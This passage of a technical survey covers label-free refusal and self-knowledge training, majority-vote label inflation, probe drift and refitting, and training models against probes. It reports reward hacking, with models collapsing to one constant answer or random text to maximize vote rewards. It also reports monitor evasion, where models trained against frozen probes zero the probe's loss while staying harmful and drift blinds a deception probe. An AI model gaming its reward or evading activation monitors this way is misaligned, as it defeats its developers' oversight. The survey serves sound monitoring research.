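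When the questions are hard, many "known" labels will rest on wrong answers. Prasad and colleagues checked their MATH preference pairs against the answer key at several vote thresholds. With a minimum of half the votes, the preferred responses were correct 57 percentage points more often than the rejected ones, so up to 43% of the preferred responses could have been wrong. Raising the minimum to 70% widened the gap to 68 points but cut the training set from 1,800 problems to about 700, and the resulting model was less accurate (14.8% against 17.4%).

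If a model replies "I don't know" ten times, a vote that counts refusals as answers would mark the question as known, because the replies agree perfectly. A labeling pass therefore has to use forced answers here too. It also has to recognize when two differently worded answers are the same, which is harder for names and descriptions than for the final number in a math problem.

### Label-free training of self-knowledge and refusal

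*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) applies voting to a model's judgments about its own abilities. In each iteration, the model proposes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. No one checks whether the model can do the task. Kale and Dhami tested the method on two open models.

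Kale and Dhami ran 30 iterations and evaluated every fifth. In their main test, the model generates a task of one type and then has to classify it the same way. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.1% by iteration 25 and then leveled off. They report this as a 28% gain, which is relative and equals 9.6 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 39.2% to 48.3%. This test measures consistency, which is close to what the training rewards, so it can't show that the judgments became more accurate.

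The external test is SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. These scores are modest. The sample had 500 questions of each type, so if F1 was calculated for one type, a model that assigned every question to that type would have scored 66.7%.

A model can also get the maximum reward by calling every task feasible. Kale and Dhami noticed that the models were drifting toward very simple or very complex tasks, where agreement was easy. They added filters that removed near-duplicates, unnatural wording and tasks with giveaway words such as "video".

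*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tests refusal training without an answer key more directly. It scores each question by the average log-probability that the untrained model gives to the words of its own greedy answer, rather than by votes, and computes this score only once. The questions with the lowest scores get "I'm not sure" as their training target, and the rest keep the model's own answer. A comparison version follows R-Tuning and uses an answer key to choose which questions to refuse.

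They trained six models on 700 factual questions and tested them on 700 others, setting the refusal threshold so that both versions answered about the same number of questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong.

| Model | Untrained | With answer key | Without answer key | Questions answered, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28% |
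| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19% |

The two versions' confidence intervals overlap for every model, which is encouraging, but the test could have missed a sizable difference. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 questions, so its error rate has a standard error of 6 points, and each model had a single training run. Both versions were also very cautious. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions and got 83.6% of those right, or about 32% of all the questions, compared with roughly 56% before training if it answered every question then.

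Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions got a wrong answer with confidence too high for the signal to flag. That figure must come from a more permissive threshold than the table's, where wrong answers made up at most 7% of all questions. It suggests that when developers try to recover the lost coverage, confidently wrong answers come back and become training targets, because the method keeps whatever the model said confidently.

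### How training on votes inflates the labels

Asaria and colleagues measured confidence once, before training. Remeasuring agreement every round creates a feedback problem, because training on the majority answer raises agreement whether or not that answer is right, and the next labeling pass then marks more questions as known.

Suppose the model answers a question ten times in each of two rounds. In round one, a wrong answer gets 5 votes, the correct answer gets 3, and two other wrong answers get 1 each. Five votes meet ScPO's minimum, so the method builds a preference pair that marks the 5-vote answer as the better one. After training on this and other pairs, the same wrong answer might get 8 votes in round two.

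| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the top answer, which is wrong | 5 | 8 |
| Votes for the correct answer | 3 | 1 |
| Votes for other answers | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the ScPO pair | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Self-consistency label (known if above half) | unknown | known |
| Answer-key label (known if at least half correct) | unknown | unknown |

The self-consistency label has changed to "known" even though the model has become worse at the question. The larger weight makes the next round push the model harder toward the wrong answer. The correct answer now ties for the fewest votes, so it has an even chance of being the rejected response. A drift measurement based on these labels would count the change as learning, and subtracting the noise floor wouldn't correct this, because the rise in agreement is real.

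After agreement rose, Prasad and colleagues raised the minimum vote share for round two to 60% on MATH and 70% on GSM8K. The number of original MATH problems that produced pairs still doubled, from about 600 to 1,200, although majority accuracy on the test set had risen by a smaller proportion, from 18.2% to 25.7%. On GSM8K, the number of problems fell from 5,300 to 1,400, probably because the minimum rose more than on MATH. The size of the known set therefore depends heavily on how developers adjust the minimum, and without an answer key they have little basis for adjusting it.

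Agreement can also rise when the reward doesn't depend on votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math with an answer key. Over 26 steps, the top answer's average share of the votes grew from 38% to 55%. The share of questions with a correct top answer was 34% at the start and 37% at the end, with no steady trend in between. A fixed threshold of one half would have labeled far more questions known at the end of the run than at the start, even though the model's accuracy by voting had barely improved.

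### Fixed labels against constantly updated ones

In reinforcement learning, the vote can be repeated at every step. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It sampled 32 responses to each math problem from the current model and gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the majority answer and 0 to the rest.

At first this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and at its peak it roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on held-out tests. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

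A model that always gives the same answer c maximizes this reward, because c is then always the majority answer and every response earns 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that answers "0" to every math problem.

Shafayat and colleagues then tested label freshness directly by training against stored majority answers from the starting model. Training stayed stable, with accuracy similar to that achieved with constantly updated labels. It stayed stable because the model can't raise its reward by changing stored labels, and always answering c earns a reward only on questions whose stored answer is c.

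Outdated labels are the main risk when there is an answer key, but without one, updating the labels is also risky, and keeping old labels was safer here. Methods that update the labels slowly are a compromise between keeping old labels and using fresh ones.

A second experiment suggests that stored labels can be useful even when many are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in a training set with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains on math and science with 70% corrupted, but Llama models got worse with 50% corrupted.

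The same researchers also trained with constantly updated majority votes, and only the math-specialized models improved. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output. The failure is therefore not limited to one model or to competition math.

Shafayat and colleagues found two other ways to limit the damage. One is to stop training early. They needed correct answers for only a held-out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test set. The other is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. Choosing that third by vote share worked as well as choosing it with an answer key. The second method is awkward for refusal training because it removes the questions that the model should learn to refuse.

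### Why wrong votes can still help

Surprisingly, majority votes can work even on problems where the majority is usually wrong. Wilson and colleagues explain that a label has little effect on its own question. Each training step adds up the updates from a whole batch, and all the questions share the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

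What matters is whether the errors add up. Let B be the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with a wrong majority answer. For each of those, take the difference between the update from the vote and the update from the answer key, and keep only the part that points away from the answer key's overall update. The size of all these parts together, relative to the answer key's update, is R, with

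R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here s_e is the typical size of one question's error, and s_g is the typical size of its answer-key update. The value ρ_e measures how much the errors of different questions point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the answer-key updates. Both are 0 when the directions are unrelated.

Suppose half of the majority answers are wrong, the sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated, larger batches cancel more of them, so R falls from 0.29 for a batch of 256 questions to 0.10 for a batch ten times larger. If ρ_e is 0.04, R is 0.71 for both batch sizes, because a larger batch does not cancel the direction the errors share.

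In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority votes were almost as unrelated as the errors from a random reward. The update still raised the expected chance of a correct answer on 82% of the 76 first-batch questions where the majority was wrong. After 20 steps, the majority had become correct on 13 of 66 difficult held-out problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

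To test the role of a shared direction, Wilson and colleagues corrupted an answer key for a smaller model. Flipping 20% of the grades at random left the direction of the update intact, with a cosine of about 1 to the correct direction. When they instead flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect responses as correct, the cosine fell to 0.29.

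Wilson and colleagues also compared fresh labels with old ones, and their result seems to contradict that of Shafayat and colleagues. At step 20, they labeled the same responses once with the current model's majority answers and once with the starting model's. The current labels were 35% correct and the old ones 33%, yet the current labels produced 98% of the useful part of the answer key's update, and the old ones only 63%. They conclude that labels must come from the current model.

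That claim is too strong. By their own account, a shorter update in the right direction acts much like a lower learning rate. The old labels turned the update about 25 degrees off course instead of 14, but it still pointed mostly the right way. Their measurement also covers a single update in a run of only 26 steps, whereas the collapse on DAPO came after hundreds. The two results are consistent if fresh votes speed up learning at first and become dangerous later. Even in the short run, the gap between the vote-based reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 in the run trained with the answer key.

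### What carries over to refusal

Except for KnowRL and the work of Asaria and colleagues, these experiments use reasoning tasks, mostly math, in which the model always tries to answer. None of them repeatedly relabels questions by vote share while training a model to refuse. The feedback fault should also occur in that setting, because it follows from how the labels are made. The reassuring result about wrong votes probably applies less well there, for two reasons.

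In math, a wrong label pushes the model toward one particular wrong answer, which differs from question to question. In refusal training, every mistaken "known" label pushes the model toward answering, and every mistaken "unknown" label pushes it toward the same sentence, "I don't know". Errors of each kind therefore push in the same direction across questions, much like the flips by response length. The two kinds cancel only if they balance, but rising agreement produces mostly mistaken "known" labels.

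Practice on other problems can fix a faulty method of calculation, which is how wrong majorities on held-out problems became correct, but it is much less likely to supply a missing fact such as a date of birth. A model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it consistently, and Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail on such widely shared misconceptions.

The model could also collapse into replying "I don't know" to every question. If the vote counts refusals, this produces perfect agreement and the maximum reward. Refusal training makes that reply common from the start, so the model would have to change less than one that collapses into giving an arbitrary number.

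Without an answer key, the cautious choice is to label questions once, using forced answers from the starting model, and keep those labels fixed. Developers who refresh the labels should write correct answers for a few hundred held-out questions and check in every round what share of those labeled known have a correct majority answer. If the known set grows while that share falls, the new labels are counting more questions as known because the model's answers agree, even though the majority answer is wrong.

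## When a correctness probe goes out of date and how to refit it

A correctness probe needs no sampling once fitted, so developers can use it to fill in labels between labeling passes or to monitor what the model knows while it trains. Both uses treat the probe only as a measurement. Rewarding the model for the probe's score is a different problem, because training then optimizes the score directly.

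### How a probe fails while the information survives

A frozen probe computes p = σ(w·h + b) from the current activations h, but its weights w and offset b were fitted to the starting model. Suppose h has only two coordinates. In the starting model, activations form a round cloud centered at (1, 0) for known questions and another centered at (−1, 0) for unknown questions, both with a spread of 1. The best probe has w = (2, 0) and b = 0, so it uses only the first coordinate.

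Training can rotate the line between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, or shift both groups of activations by the same amount. Neither change brings the groups closer together, so a new probe would separate them as well as before, but the frozen probe can do much worse.

| Change in the activations | AUC, frozen | AUC, refitted | Unknown questions the frozen probe scores above 0.5 |
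|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 16% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 | 19% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 31% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Both clouds move by (1.5, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 69% |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives the formula behind the AUC figures for clouds of this kind. If the centers are d spreads apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a rotation by θ, the separation along the frozen probe falls to d cos θ. The cosine falls slowly at first, so a 30° rotation lowers the AUC only slightly.

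In the last row, the move raises every score by the same amount before σ is applied. The ranking doesn't change, so AUC doesn't either, but most unknown questions now count as known. Correcting b fixes this, whereas a rotation requires new weights.

### Refitting with old labels, or relabeling first

For many probes, the label depends only on the text. For example, whether a prompt contains someone's phone number doesn't depend on which model processes it. Developers can therefore run the same texts through the new model, record the activations and refit the probe with the old labels. This also works for a probe on finished answers, like those in *LUMOS*, as long as the answers in its dataset stay the same, because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it.

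A probe that predicts whether the model can answer a question needs new labels as well. Suppose the starting model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and after training it can answer 80 new ones but can no longer answer 20 of the original 600. The old labels are now wrong for 100 questions. A probe that fits them perfectly on the new activations will predict what the starting model knew, and it will still get a perfect score when tested against the same labels. Developers therefore have to sample forced answers from the current model and grade them before refitting the probe.

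Developers can also repair the probe without labels. They run a set of texts through the old and new models, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations. For correctness, this has the same weakness as refitting with old labels. The better the map reproduces the old activations, the closer the probe's scores are to those from before training. The scores may still reflect some new knowledge, since one linear map can't undo every change in the activations for individual questions, but this method is a poor substitute for relabeling if many answers have changed.

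### How much of the loss refitting recovers

The broadest test is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), which fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. It covered four monitored properties, six layers and five random subsets of the training data, for 2,520 comparisons in total.

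Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, did almost no harm to the probes, but fine-tuning did much more. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, lowered the median AUC by 0.037, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model, lowered the median by 0.057. About 14% of the probes in each group ended with an AUC below 0.70.

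When a probe's AUC falls slightly, its detection rate at a strict threshold can fall by more. The median AUC of the probe for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but the share of true cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

Probes refitted on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases Duan checked. Realignment without labels also worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The criterion for success was lenient (recovering half the lost AUC or returning to an AUC above 0.70), but typical results far exceeded it. The probe for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861; it was 0.855 before the update.

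Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a more extreme version in small models, where frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations restored them fully. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what they had lost, so real drift also involves stretching and skewing that the two-dimensional example leaves out.

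Refitting restored less accuracy in a study of reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, September 2026) used public checkpoints of a model trained with GRPO on a coding reward. Each prompt paired several entities with tasks, added distracting text, and asked for one entity's task, which the probe had to identify from the model's activations. Across training, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a frozen probe and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint.

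Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half. The correct task is stated in the prompt, so outdated labels can't explain the remaining 0.072. The information may have become weaker or harder for a linear probe to extract. In a related test, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510, which is consistent with a real loss, but refitted probes showed no clear trend there. The 0.072 is therefore less certain than the gap between the two probes.

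Training can also remove information from a model's activations, and refitting a probe can't recover it. In one of Dingeto's experiments, an extra training objective had made certain words easy to detect in the activations of a 160-million-parameter model. When ordinary fine-tuning continued without that objective, the AUC of freshly fitted probes dropped from about 0.99 to 0.80 within 2,000 steps, close to the AUC for a model never trained with the objective.

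### Frozen probes that kept working

In October 2026, Tsatsos reported that probes for harmful requests still worked after much heavier training. He fitted them on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

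The round-cloud formula predicts that frozen probes will keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions at right angles to w, which don't affect the score.

Refitting would still have improved the scores. The classes were easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, and probes fitted on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones. A frozen probe can keep its old score and still do worse than a new probe would. The transferred probes' outputs also shifted. At the default threshold, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled models.

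None of these studies tracks whether a model can answer a question. The closest evidence comes from *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026), which predicted success on knowledge, math, reasoning and coding questions. They sampled and graded new answers at every checkpoint, so each probe was tested against up-to-date labels. Their probe is a small transformer that takes activations from every layer. The table compares the earliest probe with one fitted at the checkpoint being tested, using average AUC across the benchmarks.

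| Model and stage | Probe fitted at | Tested at | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, pretraining | step 200,000 | step 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| Apertus 8B, pretraining | step 400,000 | step 2,627,000 | 0.743 | 0.786 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, post-training | checkpoint 100 | checkpoint 400 | 0.742 | 0.729 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, post-training | checkpoint 200 | checkpoint 1200 | 0.787 | 0.778 |

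Over more than a million steps of pretraining, the frozen probes scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than refitted ones. During post-training, which is closer to refusal training, they did as well as the refitted ones or slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be noise. On MMLU, the benchmark that depends most on knowledge, the frozen Think probe scored 0.011 lower than the refitted one. The labels were new each time, so the frozen probes must have tracked at least some of the changes in what the model could do.

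The probes were worse at tracking the overall success rate than at ranking questions. When Liu and colleagues damaged a model by adding random noise to its weights, its average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The AUC was still 0.76, so a developer who used such a probe to label questions would have ranked them reasonably well but marked far too many as known.

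Another approach makes the probe's inputs less dependent on one version of the model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) choose a few hundred example texts as anchors. They join the activations from many layers into one vector for each text, then describe each new text by the angles between its vector and those of the anchors. They fit the probe on these angles.

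Tests on two Qwen2.5 models used probes for unsafe prompts and fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples of refusing harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a 100-point scale) on the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 to 8 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. Anchored probes lost 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and at most 1.2 on the larger one.

It isn't clear that the anchors caused the improvement. When the whole space rotates, a vector's angles to the anchors stay the same only if the anchors rotate too, but recomputing the anchors with the updated model didn't reliably help. The anchored probes also combined six layers, while each ordinary probe used one. When restricted to a single layer, anchored probes lost 6.5 to 13 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, more than ordinary probes in every setting. The right comparison, an ordinary probe on all six layers,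 is missing.

Bakker and Louizos also predicted whether a model's solution to a math problem would be correct. Anchored probes fitted on other models reached an AUC of 78.0, about the same as ordinary probes fitted on the model itself. But on GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 52.4, close to chance, while a probe fitted on that model scored 78.7. Probes transfer between models too unreliably to replace a check on the current model.

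### Why the studies disagree

How much training changes the model explains some of the differences. Tsatsos also found that checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base model's, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998. Probe AUC moved by no more than 0.002. The GRPO run that Ravulapalli and Chadha examined clearly changed its model more, so knowing only that a model was trained by reinforcement learning is little help in predicting whether a probe will last. Probes can also survive a large change, as they did in the distilled models.

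The property a probe detects matters at least as much. In Duan's benchmark, the share of probes that lost 0.05 or more was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The last category uses XSTest, as Tsatsos did, so the two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace narrow, specific properties more easily than broad ones. Whether a model knows a particular fact could be either a narrow property or a broad one.

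Results can differ even when probes test for the same property. Bakker and Louizos used XSTest and one of Duan's models, but their ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points on average, compared with Duan's median of half a point. A few badly damaged layers affect an average more than a median, and Duan's median includes quantized models, where the probes were unharmed. The fine-tuning data also differed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the direction controlling whether a model refuses harmful requests transfers poorly to later versions. That study added the direction to the model's activations to change its behavior, which is a harder test than ranking prompts.

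A probe can go out of date even when the training objective doesn't involve it. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that, during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, drift in the activations could stop a deception probe from detecting deceptive output even when there was no penalty based on the probe's score.

### A check that tells when to refit

Neither the training method nor the angle of rotation predicts the loss well, so developers need to measure it on their own model. A small set of graded questions held out from training is enough.

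1. At each check, sample forced answers to these questions from the current model and grade them to get new labels.
2. Record the current activations, using the same prompt and layer as the frozen probe.
3. Fit a new probe on four fifths of the questions and score both probes on the remaining fifth. Repeat until every fifth has served as the test set, and average the AUCs.
4. Compute the gap, the refitted probe's AUC minus the frozen probe's. Resample the questions many times to get a 95% confidence interval.
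5. Refit if the whole interval is above zero.
6. Compare the frozen probe's average prediction with the share of forced answers that are correct. If only this is off, adjust b.

The frozen probe has to be compared with a new probe trained on the current model, not with its own earlier score, because the task itself may have become easier or harder.

With 500 questions, half of them known, an AUC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. The standard error of the gap between the two probes is smaller because both are tested on the same questions. It is about 0.015 if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, so a gap of 0.03 is just large enough to trigger a refit. A test of this size would catch a loss like the one in the GRPO study but miss most of those in the distillation study. Detecting a gap of 0.015 takes about 2,000 questions. Label noise makes small gaps even harder to detect.

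A probe fitted on 400 examples is also weaker than one fitted on thousands, which biases the check toward keeping the frozen probe. Developers can measure this bias by running the check once before training. If the small-sample probe scores 0.02 AUC below the original before training, and a new small-sample probe scores 0.03 above the original later, then refitting can recover about 0.05 AUC. If the check shows that a refit is needed, developers should fit the new probe on a larger relabeled sample.

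The faster the activations change, the more often the probe needs checking. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports one run in which the overlap between the model's active features (patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations) and those of the starting model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. Gradual drift like this suits regular checks, including an early one to measure how quickly the gap opens. In the same run, the layers near the output changed most, which favors probes at earlier layers, although Duan found the worst QLoRA damage in the middle layers.

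If both probes get worse together, refitting won't help. Developers can try another layer, or go back to sampling answers.

Refusal training adds a risk that none of these studies covers. As a model learns to say "I don't know", its activations at the end of a question may start to reflect the coming refusal. A probe could then achieve a high AUC by predicting refusals, while giving low scores to questions the model could answer correctly but has begun to refuse. Forced answers provide the labels needed to detect this, but the overall AUC can still be high if most refusals are justified. Developers should also compute the AUC on the refused questions alone, where predicting refusal no longer helps.

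## Training the model on a probe's score and refitting the probe in turn

Some developers reward a model for its probe score, because a probe takes far less compute to run than a grader. Besides drift, a frozen probe can then fail because training reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the model's behavior.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, moving all the activations along the probe's weights w made the frozen probe classify most unknown questions as known. Drift would move the activations in exactly that direction only by coincidence. When the model is rewarded for the probe's score, however, that direction is the shortest route to a higher reward, because w·h grows fastest when the activation h moves along w.

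The pressure that training puts on the probe depends on how the score is used. It is strongest when developers include the probe in the loss, because the gradient then passes through the probe and directly determines how the activations should change. It is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the score is only a number attached to each rollout, so training can reinforce only changes that appear in the sampled rollouts. It is weakest when the probe ranks a fixed set of responses once, before training starts.

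The score also has to differ between responses. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. It found that a probe could be accurate and calibrated on held-out examples and still give nearly the same reward to everything the current model wrote, which left almost nothing to learn from. A correctness probe applied at the end of the question gives every rollout in a GRPO group the same score, because the rollouts share the question, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. For refusal training, the probe would have to read the finished response, or a rule would have to combine its score with whether the model answered or refused.

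### IPoET: updating the model and the estimator in turn

*When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the closest test of refitting schedules, IPoET, or iterative policy-estimator training. The method is meant to produce a reliable confidence score for each answer. The "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The estimator is a second full language model with a linear output. It reads the question and the response, then computes a confidence s = w·h + b from the hidden state h at the last token, cut off at 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the whole estimator to minimize (s − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

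1. Warm up the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, which also gives it a stable output format.
2. Sample responses from this policy, grade them against the answer key, and fit the estimator.
3. Freeze the estimator and train the policy with GRPO, using eight responses per question.
4. Freeze the policy, sample and grade new responses, and continue training the estimator from its current weights at a lower learning rate.
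5. Return to step 3 for another round.

The reward in step 3 is

R = R_fmt + z − (s − z)²,

where R_fmt rewards the required format. The last term is largest when the estimator's confidence matches the grade. Leaving out the format term, a correct answer earns 0.99 if s is 0.9 and 0.64 if s is 0.4. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if s is 0.9 and −0.01 if s is 0.1. Correct answers always earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so the policy can't gain by giving an easily recognized wrong answer in place of a correct one.

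This reward is much harder to exploit than a probe score alone. Raising s on a wrong answer lowers the reward, because z still comes from the answer key. The estimator's weights are also separate from the policy's, so the policy can influence the estimator only through the text it writes.

The table compares IPoET with an estimator fitted once, after the warm-up. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and Big-Math contains math problems. The last two columns give the average AUC on datasets outside the training domain.

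| Policy and training set | Accuracy, once | Accuracy, IPoET | AUC, once | AUC, IPoET | Other datasets, once | Other datasets, IPoET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.2% | 63.3% | 0.757 | 0.800 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 61.6% | 64.6% | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.746 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 74.4% | 74.2% | 0.862 | 0.878 | 0.684 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Big-Math | 53.8% | 56.5% | 0.789 | 0.824 | 0.616 | 0.622 |

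The largest of the four gains is from 0.757 to 0.800, and the smallest is 0.009. These results come from the second round, so they involve one policy update with the estimator's feedback and one refit.

Some of the gain came from the policy update alone, before any refitting. On HotpotQA with Qwen, updating the policy while the first estimator was still frozen raised the AUC and narrowed the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.087 to 0.055. Xu, Wang and colleagues report that the refit then improved the estimates further, especially on other datasets. But it widened the confidence gap on HotpotQA to 0.107, larger than before the policy update. The frozen estimator evidently remained useful through one phase of training against it, at least when the reward included an answer key.

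IPoET's policy trained for longer than the policy behind the once-fitted estimator, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of more training. The researchers could have separated the two by training the plain policy for the same extra steps and then fitting an estimator to it, but they didn't run this control. They did give the extra steps to a competing method in which the model states its confidence in words, and that method's AUC barely changed (0.596 to 0.606).

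### What the schedule comparisons found

The researchers also compared update schedules, using Qwen each time. The Brier score in the table is the average of (s − z)², so lower is better.

| Schedule | Training set | AUC | Brier | AUC, other datasets | Brier, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | HotpotQA | 0.800 | 0.184 | 0.738 | 0.170 |
| Joint | HotpotQA | 0.773 | 0.209 | 0.737 | 0.180 |
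| Two phases of 200 steps | Big-Math | 0.878 | 0.100 | 0.698 | 0.206 |
| Four phases of 100 steps | Big-Math | 0.873 | 0.102 | 0.696 | 0.198 |

Joint training updates the policy and the estimator at the same time. It lowered the policy's accuracy on HotpotQA from 62.2% after the warm-up to 60.5%, while alternating training raised it to 63.3%. On other datasets, accuracy was 58.4% with joint training and 62.3% with alternating training. The researchers attribute the difference to the estimator having to fit responses that keep changing while the policy is trained on an out-of-date estimator. This is the clearest result of the three schedule tests, and it favors finishing one model's training phase before starting the other's.

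How often training alternated between updating the model and refitting the probe made little difference. With the same data and number of updates, two long phases did better than four short ones on three of the four measures and worse on the fourth, but the largest difference was 0.008. A third round left the AUC on math unchanged, raised it marginally on other datasets, and made the Brier score slightly worse on both. Nearly all of the benefit in this setting came from the first refit.

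Fitting the estimator for longer did more damage than choosing a bad schedule. In a separate test on HotpotQA, its Brier score on other datasets rose from 0.184 to 0.258 as training continued, while its error on the training data kept falling. The researchers therefore gave every refit a short, fixed budget. Developers who refit a probe should use held-out questions to decide when to stop, because a probe that overfits its sample can be worse than the one it replaces.

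These results may not carry over to refusal. A linear probe on the policy's own activations has far fewer weights to overfit than a full model, but training the policy can change the activations the probe reads. IPoET's policy also tries to answer every question, so learned refusals never hide which questions it can answer. A developer could add refusal afterwards by withholding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, as Che and colleagues propose. If the policy learned to refuse during training, the fresh responses in step 4 would have to be forced answers.

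### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests the situation IPoET avoids, in which the gradient passes through a probe on the model's own activations and no answer key or grader corrects the score. The researchers trained against probes for harmful content in two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behavior they had removed. They also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty.

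At each step the model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The probe gives every token in them a score z(h) = w·h + b, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The loss for a token is max(0, 1 + z(h)), so it falls to zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term penalizes the model for changing its answers to ordinary instructions. After each model update, the researchers treated the probe in one of three ways:

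- A frozen probe keeps its original weights.
- An updated probe continues training from its current weights, using the current model's activations.
- A retrained probe starts again from scratch on those activations.

Another experiment used groups of 16 probes with a nonlinear first stage. A positive score from any probe in a group counts as a detection. The table gives harmfulness on 40 held-out prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

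| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the loss went to zero while the models stayed harmful. Refitting the probes made a large difference in every row. Updating them did better than retraining them in three rows and worse in the fourth, but 40 prompts are too few to separate the closer results.

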